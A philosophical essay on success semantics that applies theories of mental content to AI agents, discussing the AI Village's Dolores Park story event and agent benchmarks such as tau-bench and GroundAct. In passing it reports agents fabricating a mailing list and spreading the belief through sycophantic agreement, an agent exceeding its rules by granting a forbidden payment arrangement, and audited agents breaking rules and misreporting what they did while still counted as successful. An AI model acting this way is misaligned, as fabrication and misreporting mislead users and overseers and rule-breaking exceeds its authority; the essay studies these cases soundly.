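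David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* shows how functions can fix content. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. According to Papineau, each call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the response would help the monkeys survive. The leopard call can therefore keep its content even if most calls are false alarms. Suppose nervous monkeys give it at every rustle, and a leopard is there one time in fifty. The occasions with a leopard still explain why monkeys run up trees when they hear the call. For Millikan, a false representation fails to fulfill its purpose, like a sperm cell that never finds an egg.

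Millikan can also define "normal conditions" without mentioning content, which Whyte and Perry could not do. For a mouse, they are roughly the conditions in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them survive. Millikan argues that they cannot be average conditions. If somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse's main disposition under them would be to explode. For a sperm cell, normal conditions can be extremely rare.

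A drawback of theories based on history is that a success comes too late to give content to the state that produced it. Millikan accepts the extreme consequence that if a cosmic accident assembled an exact double of you, its heart would have no function, however well it pumped. She compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but lacks its underlying nature. It is harder to accept that the double's thoughts would have no content, as with the chance duplicate of Ophelia's map.

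On this theory, though, a new thought can have content before it has led to any success. A thing can have a *derived* function, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it. If a mechanism has the function of guiding an animal to food by storing memories of where food is, then a memory of a new place has the function of guiding the animal to food as soon as it is stored. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, uses this part of Millikan's theory against the objection that the theory can't account for evolutionarily new contents such as democracy.

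### Surprising success and flukes

A success can also be surprising without being a fluke. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, draws this distinction using Davidson's case of a man who presses hard on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten legible copies but with no confidence that it is working. Michael Thompson and Will Small think that if he gets only one attempt and succeeds, he is as lucky as someone who wins the lottery. Kirley disagrees, because making ten copies would show an ability that the man could use again in similar circumstances, while winning the lottery shows no such ability.

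A high rate of success doesn't rule out luck either. Kirley imagines a game in which you name a number from one to six, roll a die and win unless your number comes up. You will win five times out of six, but each win is still a matter of luck. You shouldn't be surprised to win, though surprise depends on what a person expects, which isn't the same as how often she succeeds. Nor does a low rate of success imply luck, since a difficult skill might work only one time in fifty.

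For Kirley, a success is a fluke if it does not manifest knowledge of how to achieve it. One sign of a fluke is that the agent's choice of means can't sensibly be called clever or stupid, given her aim. Peter, a chess player, remembers that one of two procedures will force checkmate but not which one. He picks one arbitrarily and wins. His choice wasn't clever, although he knew more than a player with no idea what to do. Even perfect reliability may not be enough for know-how. If a secret admirer at the lottery company rigged every draw in Kirley's favour, he would win every time he played and still not know how to win the lottery.

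Know-how, like intention, already has content, so a theory of content can't rely on Kirley's test as it stands, but it can restate part of the test without assuming content. If the man with the carbon paper presses harder, the marks go through more sheets, but a lottery player who picks a different number doesn't improve his chances. An observer can establish both facts by varying the behaviour, without deciding what either man believes. In the rigged lottery, buying a ticket affects whether the player wins but his choice of number doesn't, so his success isn't evidence of what his thoughts about numbers represent.

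### What explains a typical success

Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics allows for both rare success and flukes. He gives up Whyte's claim that true beliefs guarantee success and asks what explains success when it happens. His definition, which González de Prado Salas quotes, applies to the parts of a representation, which are roughly like the words in a sentence. A part "a" refers to a thing *a* if and only if actual and possible actions based on representations containing "a" are "typically successful, when they are, at least partly because of something about *a*".

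The words "when they are" allow for most of the actions to fail. Defining reference for the parts of a thought also helps with thoughts that people seldom or never act on. Someone may act only once on the belief that her aunt's spare key is under the blue flowerpot, but she thinks about her aunt, keys and flowerpots on many other occasions.

Low rates of success are still a problem because of the word "typically". In the game show, contestants look for a cheque, and a billionaire in the audience sometimes pays contestants who choose her favourite box. Suppose the hints are so poor that contestants find the cheque in 1 game out of 100, and the billionaire pays in 2 others. Two thirds of the successes then have nothing to do with where the cheque is. If better hints led contestants to the cheque in 90 games, her 2 payments would be a small share of the successes. In general, if *s* is the rate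 of proper successes and *f* the rate of flukes, flukes make up *f*/(*s* + *f*) of all successes, so the smaller *s* is, the fewer flukes it takes to make them typical.

Blackburn could reply that his definition also covers possible actions, including choices of boxes that the billionaire doesn't care about. This would exclude her, but not a benefactor who paid contestants no matter which box they chose. He could also deny that "typical" means "most frequent". González de Prado Salas agrees that it arguably can't mean this, but doubts that we can identify typical successes in any other sense without already knowing what the representation is about.

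Ernest Sosa's archer example helps show which kinds of luck a theory of content has to exclude. According to a review of his *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sosa calls an attempt accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it manifests competence, and apt if it succeeds *because* of that competence. When one gust blows a skilful archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, as in Ward's case, her shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

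If Blackburn required aptness, this shot wouldn't count, but it is good evidence of what the archer represented. The two gusts cancelled out, so the arrow landed where she had aimed, and it hit the target only because she was right about where the target was. Had the target stood a metre to the left, she would have aimed there and, with the same gusts, hit it. Suppose a second archer misjudges the target's position by a metre and hits it because a single gust offsets her mistake. Her success depends on an error, like that of the traveller with the fast watch. Both archers were lucky by Sosa's distinction, which is about what a performer deserves credit for, but only the second archer's success is misleading evidence of what she represented.

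Blackburn's other difficulty concerns successes that involve no luck. When a bird catches a flying insect, the insect's position helps to explain the catch, but so do gravity and the air that holds the bird up. Why does the bird's representation refer to the insect and not to the air? Blackburn is optimistic that, across the different actions based on a representation, only the thing it refers to will help to explain all the successes. González de Prado Salas objects that other conditions may be constant too, as with the pot of boiling water. For example, everything the bird does about flying insects might require certain weather.

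Blackburn also suggests that explanations are contrastive, so they can leave out general background conditions such as oxygen and gravity. González de Prado Salas replies that the weather may not be such a condition, because the bird may not need it when it hunts worms under water. What an explanation leaves out also depends on who is asking. Someone studying aerodynamics will mention the air, while someone else may leave out the insect's path through the air, even though the bird may well represent it.

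Rare success makes the contrastive reply even weaker, a point González de Prado Salas doesn't discuss. Suppose a bird hunts on a very windy coast. It always represents the insect's position correctly, but gusts spoil 99 attacks out of 100. A lull in the wind explains why it caught one insect and missed the others. The insect's position doesn't explain this, because the bird represented it correctly every time. A theory that used such contrasts to determine content would therefore imply that the bird represents a lull in the wind.

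Millikan's account still faces the problem of background conditions. González de Prado Salas points out that the conditions of an organism's past successes normally include many that merely made success possible. For example, there was air around every time the bird's ancestors caught an insect. The bird's evolutionary history explains why rare success is no objection, but it doesn't by itself explain why the bird's state is about the insect rather than the air.

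### Raising the chance of success

Nanay, too, claims only that a correct representation makes success more likely, not that it guarantees success. He applies this to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately guide an action. To pick up an apple, for example, a person has to represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how much it weighs.

Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs. When people put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, they at first throw a ball to the left of a basket, and then learn to get it in. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Something that guides their throws changes during this time, but Nanay argues that their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same.

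On his account, a pragmatic representation has the content C if and only if the action it guides is more likely to succeed when C holds than when it doesn't:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

C must raise the chance of success whatever else is in the agent's mind. A correct representation of an apple's position meets this condition, because it helps an agent grasp the apple whatever else she is confused about. The belief that there are cookies in the cupboard doesn't, because its truth won't help someone who is confused about where the kitchen is. A further clause selects the right action when one is part of another, as reaching is part of grasping, so that the representation guiding a grasp is about what makes the whole grasp succeed, not just the reach.

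The inequality doesn't require success to be common. It holds even if C raises the chance of success only from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Nanay can also answer Brandom without Whyte's no-impediments belief, since an apple that explodes when someone touches it no longer refutes the theory.

González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions raise the chance of success. A frog in the northern hemisphere that shoots its tongue at a fly is more likely to catch it if the fly is also in the northern hemisphere, but the frog surely doesn't represent hemispheres. Even a false condition can meet the requirement. If the frog's tongue sometimes lands slightly to the right of where it aims, the frog is more likely to catch a fly there than a fly that could be anywhere else in the universe.

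This last argument depends on how likely the fly is to be in each place. Suppose the frog catches a fly 80 per cent of the time if the fly is where it aims, 10 per cent of the time if the fly is a centimetre to the right, and otherwise never. The result is then different for a frog that usually aims at the right place and for one that seldom does:

| | Good aim | Poor aim |
|---|---|---|
| Fly is where the frog aims | 90% | 1% |
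| Fly is a centimetre to the right | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of a catch if the fly is a centimetre to the right | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a catch if it is not | 76% | 0.8% |

The frog with good aim is less likely to succeed when the fly is a centimetre to the right, so Nanay's account correctly excludes that content. The frog with poor aim catches only about one fly in a hundred, but its chance of success is more than ten times higher when the fly is in that position. The objection is therefore strongest when success is rare.

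Nanay could choose the condition that raises the chance of success *most*, which for both frogs is that the fly is where they aim. González de Prado Salas anticipates this. A frog may represent only that the fly is somewhere in a certain region and shoot at the middle. Its chance of success is highest if the fly is exactly in the middle, which is more than the frog represents. The chance is also higher if no gust of wind or falling leaf gets in the way. Once we add every such condition, the content guarantees success, and probability no longer helps. Restricting the account to normal circumstances would only bring back Perry's principle, which works without probabilities.

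In *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, Foxall and Pinheiro (2022) add that Nanay overlooks false perceptions that are useful by accident. This seems a lesser problem, since a comparison of chances can still hold despite occasional accidents. Foxall and Pinheiro also cite Dokic and Engel's view that a probabilistic principle doesn't avoid the problem of obstacles, because indefinitely many obstacles also affect how likely an action is to succeed.

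### One parcel in a hundred

Applying these theories to an AI agent goes beyond what their defenders claim. Suppose an agent tries to send a hundred parcels to an office and only one arrives. Before each attempt, the same internal state leads the agent to request a courier, and its engineers want to know whether this state represents the office as open.

On Millikan's theory, the engineers would have to find out whether the state, or the mechanism that produces it, exists because earlier states of the same kind led to deliveries when the office was open. Selection by training might provide such a history. Today's 99 failures and one delivery would not change whether the state has content. The engineers would also need to compare the agent with versions that lacked the state, since a few parcels might have arrived anyway.

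Blackburn's theory would require an explanation of the delivery. It counts in favour of the content if the parcel arrived because the office was open and the courier could hand it over, but counts for little if a neighbour found the parcel in the street and carried it over the next morning. A single success can't show which explanation is typical, and at this rate the engineers would need about 2,000 attempts to collect 20 deliveries. They would also have to avoid the mistake about the windy coast. If the office was open on all hundred occasions and the courier's vans broke down on 99, a working van set the successful attempt apart, but that doesn't make the state a representation of vans.

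To apply Nanay's theory, the engineers would compare attempts made when the office was open with attempts made when it was closed. A delivery rate of 1 per cent against 0.1 per cent would be the right kind of difference, even though both rates are low. But the theory covers only states that immediately guide an action, and Foxall and Pinheiro explain that Nanay means basic actions, which an agent doesn't perform by doing something else. For example, an agent books a rail ticket to Inverness online by pressing the key that completes the booking, so only the key press is a basic action.

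The agent's nearest equivalent to pressing a key is writing out a request. Whether the request succeeds depends mostly on whether it is in the form the courier's service accepts, and little on an office's opening hours. Nanay accepts a similar result for people. If Judy slaps Archibald Leach, whose stage name was Cary Grant, the state that guides her hand represents where his face is but not who he is. Similarly, the state that guides the agent's request might represent the required format without representing the office. The agent could then succeed at 99 of its 100 basic actions while only one parcel arrived, and those 99 successes would not make the state about the office.

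## A public gathering arranged by AI agents

On 18 June 2025, 23 people met in Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear a science-fiction story called "Resonance". AI agents had written the story, chosen the park, advertised the event and found someone to read aloud. The agents were part of the AI Village, a project in which the research initiative AI Digest gives several language models their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and lets the public watch. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* credits the story to two of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4), two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and o3) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four agents at a time worked on the event for two hours a day over about a month, and visitors could write to them in the chat.

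The agents' goal was to celebrate the story with 100 people, so strictly speaking they failed. They had lowered their expectations by the day before, though, when Sonnet told the reader to expect 20 to 25 people. The evening did fulfil a more modest desire, that people come to a certain part of the park at seven o'clock and hear the story. A success semanticist can try to use this success.

### How people came to be in the park

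o3 was in charge of finding a venue and assumed it had a budget, which nobody had given it. Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. A free room at the Oakland library looked better, but it closed at 5:30 on Saturdays and the event was to start at 7. That detail comes from AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by a language model, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. After about three weeks, staff told the agents to stop looking and pick a public park, and o3 picked Dolores Park.

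Staff also provided someone to stream the event but left the agents to find a person to lead it. Sonnet asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered the day before the event. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo quotes Sonnet's reply, which told her to come to the "south flat area near the 20th St restrooms" by 6:30. She wrote back three times and got no answer because the agents were offline, but she went anyway.

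The table lists the main links in the chain. The beliefs in it are interpretations of what the agents wrote and did, worded as they would be for a human organiser.

| What the agents seem to have believed | What they sent | What others supplied or corrected | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could afford to rent a room | Emails to venues | Staff told them to choose a park | Correction by a helper |
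| Their links led to the sign-up form | Links that gave an error | Visitors taught them to paste links instead of typing them | Output that did not express the plan, then correction |
| They needed a person to read the story in the park | A request on Twitter, then an email with the place and time | Schiavo volunteered and came | Planned route |
| Posts and a sign-up form would bring an audience | Posts on Twitter and the form | Mostly people whom Schiavo knew came | Planned route or consequential deviance |
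| The story would be readable in the park | Slides, and a QR code made from the wrong file | Schiavo brought a laptop and a satellite connection, because phone reception there is bad | Correction by a helper |
| Each choice in the story led to the right continuation | Slides with a broken branch | Schiavo reported the fault and the agents edited the slides | Correction by a helper |
| They could buy a pizza | Attempts to order without a credit card | Strangers gave the group pizza | Coincidence |

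The mistyped links are the closest thing here to basic deviance, which arises between an agent's states and its output. But the slackening of the climber's hands in Davidson's example caused him to lose his companion, while the broken links didn't help anyone reach the park. The links may not have been slips at all. o3 may have had the right address and mistyped it, or it may have misremembered the address and typed what it remembered, in which case it had a false belief. We can't tell which happened unless we already know what its states were about.

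The audience may be an example of consequential deviance. Schiavo writes that she knew most of the people there, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, but she doesn't say whether she had invited them. The agents had recruited her to read. If she also brought the audience, the agents' messages drew people to the park by a route the agents hadn't planned. But eight people had signed up before she volunteered, and few organisers know in advance how word will spread. The case seems closer to the striker's deflected shot than to the stampede of boars.

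The agents also wanted to thank Schiavo with food, and she suggested cheese pizza. While they tried one delivery website after another, a man from a running group picnicking nearby came over and offered the audience some spare cheese pizzas. The attempts to order had no effect on the runners, so no causal chain, deviant or otherwise, connected the agents' wish for pizza to its arrival. By Kirley's distinction, the pizza was a fluke, whereas the gathering was at most a surprise. The runners would still have brought cheese pizza if the agents had tried to order sushi, but Schiavo would presumably have gone to Golden Gate Park if Sonnet's email had named it.

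If the agents had announced a different park, the event might have succeeded there instead. Organisers set an event's location by announcing it, so the crowd in Dolores Park doesn't show that the agents had got the location right. They could, however, have been wrong about the park itself, such as whether it had a flat area near the restrooms or whether people could use it at seven.

### When helpers correct a mistake

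Suppose the agents believe that people can meet at a certain place at seven. The figures below are invented. Without helpers, an event succeeds 90 per cent of the time when this belief is true and 10 per cent when it is false, perhaps because a few guests find each other outside the locked gate. Success is therefore nine times as likely if the belief is true. Someone who initially thought the belief equally likely to be true or false should be 90 per cent confident that it was true after hearing that the event succeeded.

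Now suppose that helpers wait at the gate and lead the guests somewhere else if the place is closed. They raise the success rate with a false belief to 85 per cent and leave the rate with a true belief at 90 per cent. After a success, the same person should be only about 51 per cent confident that the belief was true. If the belief was either true every time or false every time, it would take 39 successes in a row to provide as much evidence as one success did without the helpers.

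These figures concern evidence that a belief is true, given what it is about. A theory of content has a harder task, because it has to work out what the belief is about from the pattern of successes. Suppose that the place is open on 30 per cent of the occasions when the agents are in this state, and that helpers are present on 80 per cent, independently of whether it is open. The success rates are:

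| | Place open | Place closed |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers present | 90% | 85% |
| No helpers | 90% | 10% |

Overall, the chance of success rises from 70 to 90 per cent if the place is open, but from 34 to about 87 per cent if helpers are present. González de Prado Salas considers, on Nanay's behalf, the option that a state's content is whatever raises the chance of success most. On that view, this state would represent that helpers are present, just as the bedridden patient turned out to believe that a nurse was watching.

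Helpers have this effect when they correct the result rather than the agent's belief. When someone told Sonnet that the sign-up form didn't work, Sonnet went to fix it, and from then on was acting on a true belief. Schiavo's satellite connection, however, made up for the bad reception whether or not the agents knew about it.

The invented figures divide in the same way. Of 100 events that begin with a false belief, 10 succeed by luck, 75 succeed because helpers rescue them, and 15 fail. If the helpers never tell the agents, the success rate with a false belief is 85 per cent. If they always tell the agents, who then correct the belief before acting, the agents act on a false belief in only 25 events, and 10 of those (40 per cent) succeed. Whether the belief is true then matters much more again.

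Telling an agent that it's wrong doesn't always work, however. o3 invented a mailing list of 93 contacts, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover it while people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, blames sycophantic agreement for spreading the belief to every agent. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a case in which people told agents that a document didn't exist and the agents took this as gaslighting. She explains that the agents keep summarizing their memories, and that after enough summaries the conclusion remains but the doubts about it are lost. A correction in the chat can therefore have no lasting effect on the state that produces the next action.

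### People have helpers too

A defender of the agents could reply that people also act through helpers. If a bride puts the wrong postcode on her invitations, all her guests may still arrive, because the post office corrects it or the guests phone one another. We would still say that her thoughts are about the church, even though she needed this help.

The theory of action offers one way to distinguish between helpers. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses John Bishop's example of an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The patient seems to move his own arm, although the causal chain runs through somebody else's intentional action. In Peacocke's case, a neurophysiologist stimulates the patient's nerves and seems to have taken over. According to Bishop, the cases differ because information about the movement returns to the patient's brain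 in the first, but only to the neurophysiologist in the second. The paper objects that the neurophysiologist could pass this information on to the patient without making the movement seem any more the patient's own.

Bishop's condition concerns bodily movements, whereas the agents had already acted, by emailing Schiavo, before she helped. But if feedback matters, it counts in the agents' favour, because they received some from the park. Schiavo counted the audience's first vote aloud so that the agents could follow it on the video stream.

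For a theory of content, it matters more that the bride also acts without helpers. She uses the same belief about where the church is to walk there, and if she is wrong she ends up somewhere else. Actions like this can connect her belief with the church even if other people correct every invitation. The agents couldn't walk to the park. Everything they did about it went through messages that a person or a service had to interpret, and interpreting a message often involves correcting it. If an invitation had said "7 PM PST", guests who took it literally would have come at eight, since San Francisco is on daylight time in June. Most people would have read it as seven by their own clocks, without noticing the correction.

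This difference between the bride and the agents is one of degree. A bedridden woman might run a charity by letter while her staff quietly corrected her mistakes, and her thoughts would still be about the charity. A success semanticist would have to say that these thoughts *would* guide her without her staff if she could get up. It is easier to take the help away from an AI agent and see what happens.

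AI Digest did something like this later in 2025, when it closed the chat to visitors. Tekofsky reports that the agents still recruited 39 participants for an experiment of their own design and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. But the tasks were different, newer models had joined the Village, and the participants and subscribers could still work out what a muddled message meant. Tekofsky also warns that the Village is not a controlled experiment.

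### What the repairs imply about the park

Sonnet's email described a flat area near the restrooms where people could meet at seven. Suppose a state in Sonnet played the role of a belief about this, even though o3 had chosen the park. Each repair of success semantics then affects what we can infer about that state from the evening's success.

If we consider all the actions the belief could lead to, we learn very little from one evening. The same belief might have led Sonnet to tell a guest which street to come in by, or to have a cake sent to the nearest corner. These actions could have failed if the park didn't exist. But they would all have relied on someone who knew what "Dolores Park" meant and could allow for small mistakes. They share the condition that such a reader is present, just as every use of the line about closing time depended on the booking service. So this repair can't yet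 exclude the reader from the belief's content.

Whyte's no-impediments belief doesn't help to determine the content of Sonnet's belief about the park either. In his later version, Sonnet would have believed that if its other beliefs were true and it sent the email, people would hear the story. That was correct, though partly because Schiavo owned a satellite connection. Whyte introduced the no-impediments belief to explain failures, and after a success it is just another true belief.

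Pragmatic closure gives a more favourable result. If the agents can act intentionally, the video stream gave them feedback that depended on the outcome itself, which the agent with the parcel lacked. That feedback put them in a position to know that nothing had kept people out of the park. As before, though, the principle presupposes that Sonnet's state has content.

Blackburn would ask what explains the success. Part of the explanation is that Dolores Park has a flat area near the restrooms, and Schiavo found it from Sonnet's description. This supports the view that Sonnet's representation refers to the park. But Schiavo's willingness to turn up without an answer also helps explain the success, and we can't tell from a single evening which explanation is typical. On Millikan's view, content depends on earlier successes, so this one came too late to give Sonnet's representation its content.

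Nanay's account doesn't give the agents' states content about the park. The Village agents worked by clicking and typing, so the states that immediately guided their actions would be about things like the position of a button. Getting that position right is still an achievement for an agent, and agents don't always manage it. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped when it was only misclicking.

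Finally, Di Nucci adopts Frankfurt's notion of guidance as an alternative to causal theories of action. The agents guided the telling of the story, at least with Schiavo's help. When the audience's first choice led to a passage that made no sense, she told them, they edited the slides, and she read on. They had much less control over whether anyone got to the park. When Schiavo hadn't answered their email after 17 minutes, they considered sending an urgent follow-up, which suggests some readiness to step in. But on the day itself they were offline until six, and she had already decided to go. If she had misread the directions that afternoon, they could have done nothing.

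At a later event, an agent had more control over where people went. In June 2026, newer agents organised a showcase at a hired venue in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!*, another timeline written by a language model, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the address was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the mistake got onto every flyer. Only 15 people came, although more than 70 had signed up. Because Opus made the correction itself, the fact that guests found the venue is better evidence of what an agent represented than the fact that Schiavo found the flat area in the park. The evidence would be stronger if the agents had worked alone, but AI Digest had given them a week of Schiavo's time, and she might have caught the mistake if Opus had missed it.

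## Repeated runs of one task: occasional and reliable success

The gathering in Dolores Park happened once, and nobody can rerun it to see whether people would come again. But engineers who test AI agents in simulated shops and offices can run the same task as often as they like. Competence should hold up over repeated runs better than luck does, so repetition helps identify which successes reveal something about an agent's states, though less than one might hope.

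### Succeeding in all of eight runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of customer-service agents and a measure of reliability. In the test, an agent talks with a customer, played by a language model, and changes orders or flight bookings in a database while following a company's rules. A run succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has given the customer all the necessary information.

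Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all the runs:

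C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 8 successes in 10 runs, for example, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or about 62 per cent.

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures. Imagine one agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the others, and another that has an even chance on every task:

| | Always solves half its tasks | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
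| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in eight runs (pass@8) | 50% | 99.6% |
| Success in all eight runs (pass^8) | 50% | 0.4% |

Real agents fall between these two. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of single runs in τ-bench's shop, but its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. If its chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent, so it must have solved some tasks much more reliably than others.

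More recently, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and staff support. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average, at 58.3 and 57.4 per cent, but Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on 46.9 per cent of the tasks (about 238) and Kimi-K3 on 17.6 per cent (about 89). In *SWE Atlas* (2026), the scores of coding agents also fell two- to threefold when the standard changed from one success in three runs to three in three.

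### Luck that repetition removes, and luck that it repeats

Repetition is most useful when a guess could easily succeed. If an agent only has to decide whether to grant a refund, tossing a coin will give the right answer half the time. Over eight runs of each task, the coin will be right every time on about one task in 256, or about two in a set of 507. Over 20 runs, the chance of a perfect record on a given task is about one in a million.

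But a low pass^k doesn't show that an agent's successes were luck. τ-bench's shop has 1,000 orders, and a task may require the agent to return one particular item from one of them and refund it to one particular card. Nobody could get that right half the time by guessing. In Kirley's terms, an agent's occasional successes at such a task may be surprising, but they aren't flukes.

A high pass^k doesn't exclude luck either, because some luck repeats. Yao and colleagues keep the customer's instructions and the starting database the same in every run of a task, so only what the two language models write can vary. Li and colleagues also reset each task to its starting state. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest flight and the agent books the first one on the list. If the cheapest flight happens to come first, it will come first in every run, and the agent will succeed each time.

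Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore distinguish consistency from robustness in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). If *p* is the share of an agent's runs of a task that succeed, its consistency on the task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They measure robustness by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as rephrasing the request, changing the format of dates or reordering the fields in the database's replies. Shuffling the list of flights would be a similar change, and the agent that books the first one would begin to fail.

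### Reliable scripts and clumsy agents

An agent can be consistent and robust because it does the same thing whatever happens. Suppose agents have to move tables in a warehouse, and half the tables are too heavy for one agent to lift. A run succeeds only if the table gets moved and the agent calls a partner when, and only when, it needs one. One agent follows a fixed script and always calls a partner. Another calls a partner only for heavy tables, but drops every second table, whatever its weight.

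| | Fixed script | Clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a partner for a heavy table | 100% | 100% |
| Calls a partner for a light table | 100% | 0% |
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Success in all eight runs | 50% | 0.4% |

These are the two agents compared earlier, now with reasons for their successes and failures. The script scores far higher on pass^8, but only the clumsy agent's behaviour depends on the weight of the table.

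Success semantics may allow that the script has a belief. Calling a partner is useful if and only if the table is heavy, much as the chicken's avoidance is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey might have said that the script believes every table to be heavy and is wrong about half of them. But the script has only this one belief, whatever table it meets. The clumsy agent has one state that makes it call a partner and another that makes it lift alone. The first leads to success only with heavy tables and the second only with light ones, so the case for saying that these states represent the table in front of it as heavy or as light is much stronger. The clumsy agent's occasional successes are therefore better evidence of such states than the script's reliable ones.

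To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the relevant fact and see whether the behaviour changes too. This test resembles Peacocke's condition that behaviour must be sensitive to the agent's intention, but the tester varies a fact and needn't know what the agent intends.

Li and colleagues describe a failed run that shows why single runs can't replace this test. A customer asks for more time to pay $210 for her car insurance. The agent looks up her record, which shows two payment arrangements in the past twelve months, the most the rules allow her. It writes this number in its notes and grants her a third arrangement. If the record had shown one arrangement, the same steps might have passed as a success, and the number would have seemed to guide the decision. Only runs with different numbers in the record could show whether the number ever guides the decision.

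### Facts that the instruction leaves out

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents take account of facts that their instructions don't mention. In its opening example, an agent has to clear a workbench that holds a mug, a 50-kilogram spool of cable and a coffee stain. The agent has to work out that it can't lift the spool alone and that it needs a cloth for the stain. The environments consist entirely of text. A program tracks rooms, objects and their properties, which the agent discovers by exploring. Picking up a cloth adds cleaning to the agent's available actions until it puts the cloth down.

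The benchmark has 1,500 of these environments and 16,592 tasks. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models on 2,800 tasks, three times each. They report that agents succeed on 85 to 96 per cent of tasks when the instruction fully specifies the action, but on only 29 to 53 per cent when something the instruction omits determines whether the action is feasible.

The fall looks less general when one separates the kinds of task. The table gives the range of success for the ten models that Wang and colleagues group together as the frontier:

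| Kind of task | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Put this cup on this table | 85.2–96.6% |
| Explicit collaboration | Open the heavy cabinet together | 85.0–93.0% |
| Tool use | Clean the table | 73.4–89.9% |
| Implicit collaboration | Move a table that is too heavy for one agent | 77.5–92.5% |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest cup | 41.9–77.8% |
| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | 54.1–79.4% |
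| Compound collaboration | Repair the television together | 32.0–53.0% |

The range of 29 to 53 per cent covers only compound collaboration, and the lowest score belongs to Qwen2.5-72B, which isn't one of the ten models. These tasks combine several difficulties, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of omitting a fact from an instruction. Comparing explicit with implicit collaboration isolates that effect better. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 92.5 to 91.0 per cent, while the older DeepSeek-V3 fell from 82 to 63. Newer models may do better still, since Opus 4.6 averaged 32.1 per cent on Li and colleagues' business tasks and Opus 5 averaged 66.5.

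Even implicit collaboration tasks don't fully distinguish the script from the clumsy agent, because if every such task needs a partner, an agent that always calls one could do well without ever comparing weights. A stricter test would give agents the same instruction about two tables that differ only in weight.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on whether a line in an agent's text is a belief. They gave some models the complete record of the environment at the start, leaving nothing to discover. Qwen2.5-72B's success at tool use rose from 56.4 to 84.0 per cent, presumably because it no longer had to search for the tools. But its success at implicit collaboration fell from 65.4 to 42.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details obscured the need for a partner. In the runs that failed for this reason, the table's weight was in the agent's text but did not guide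 its action as it should have. On a theory that explains content by action, the presence of a line about the weight is therefore poor evidence that the agent believes anything about it.

Tests with changing facts can also go wrong, because an agent that ignores a change will still pass if the change makes no difference to success. *EnvOS* (2026) examines how computer-using agents cope with changes during a task, such as when somebody silently modifies a record they have already read. In an exploratory part of the work, five test cases were useless because a deliberately flawed strategy succeeded even after the change.

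These simulations can also show only so much about whether an agent's states are about the world. In GroundAct, the table's weight is an entry in a program's record, and no table exists apart from that record. An agent that responds perfectly to the weight may have states only about the entry. To find out whether its states are about tables, a tester would need to use real tables and records that are sometimes wrong, and see whether the agent tries to check the records.

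### Successes that break the rules

Repeated success can also hide how the agent succeeded. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the company's rules by returning an item without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, audited τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four runs of each task. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each agent had obeyed the rules, stated them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes, depending on the model and the kind of task, failed at least one of these requirements. When only successes that met every requirement counted, GPT-5's pass^4 on the retail tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.24, and Mistral's from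 0.46 to 0.03. The researchers checked by hand all 131 airline successes that the judge had faulted and agreed with it in about 94 to 95 per cent of them, but this check could not find violations that the judge had missed.

Most of these successes weren't lucky in the sense that matters for content. When an agent misquotes the refund policy to a customer but enters the correct refund, the refund may still depend on its having read the right order. Only about a third of the faults in GPT-5's airline runs were actions that broke the rules. The rest were in what it said or failed to do.

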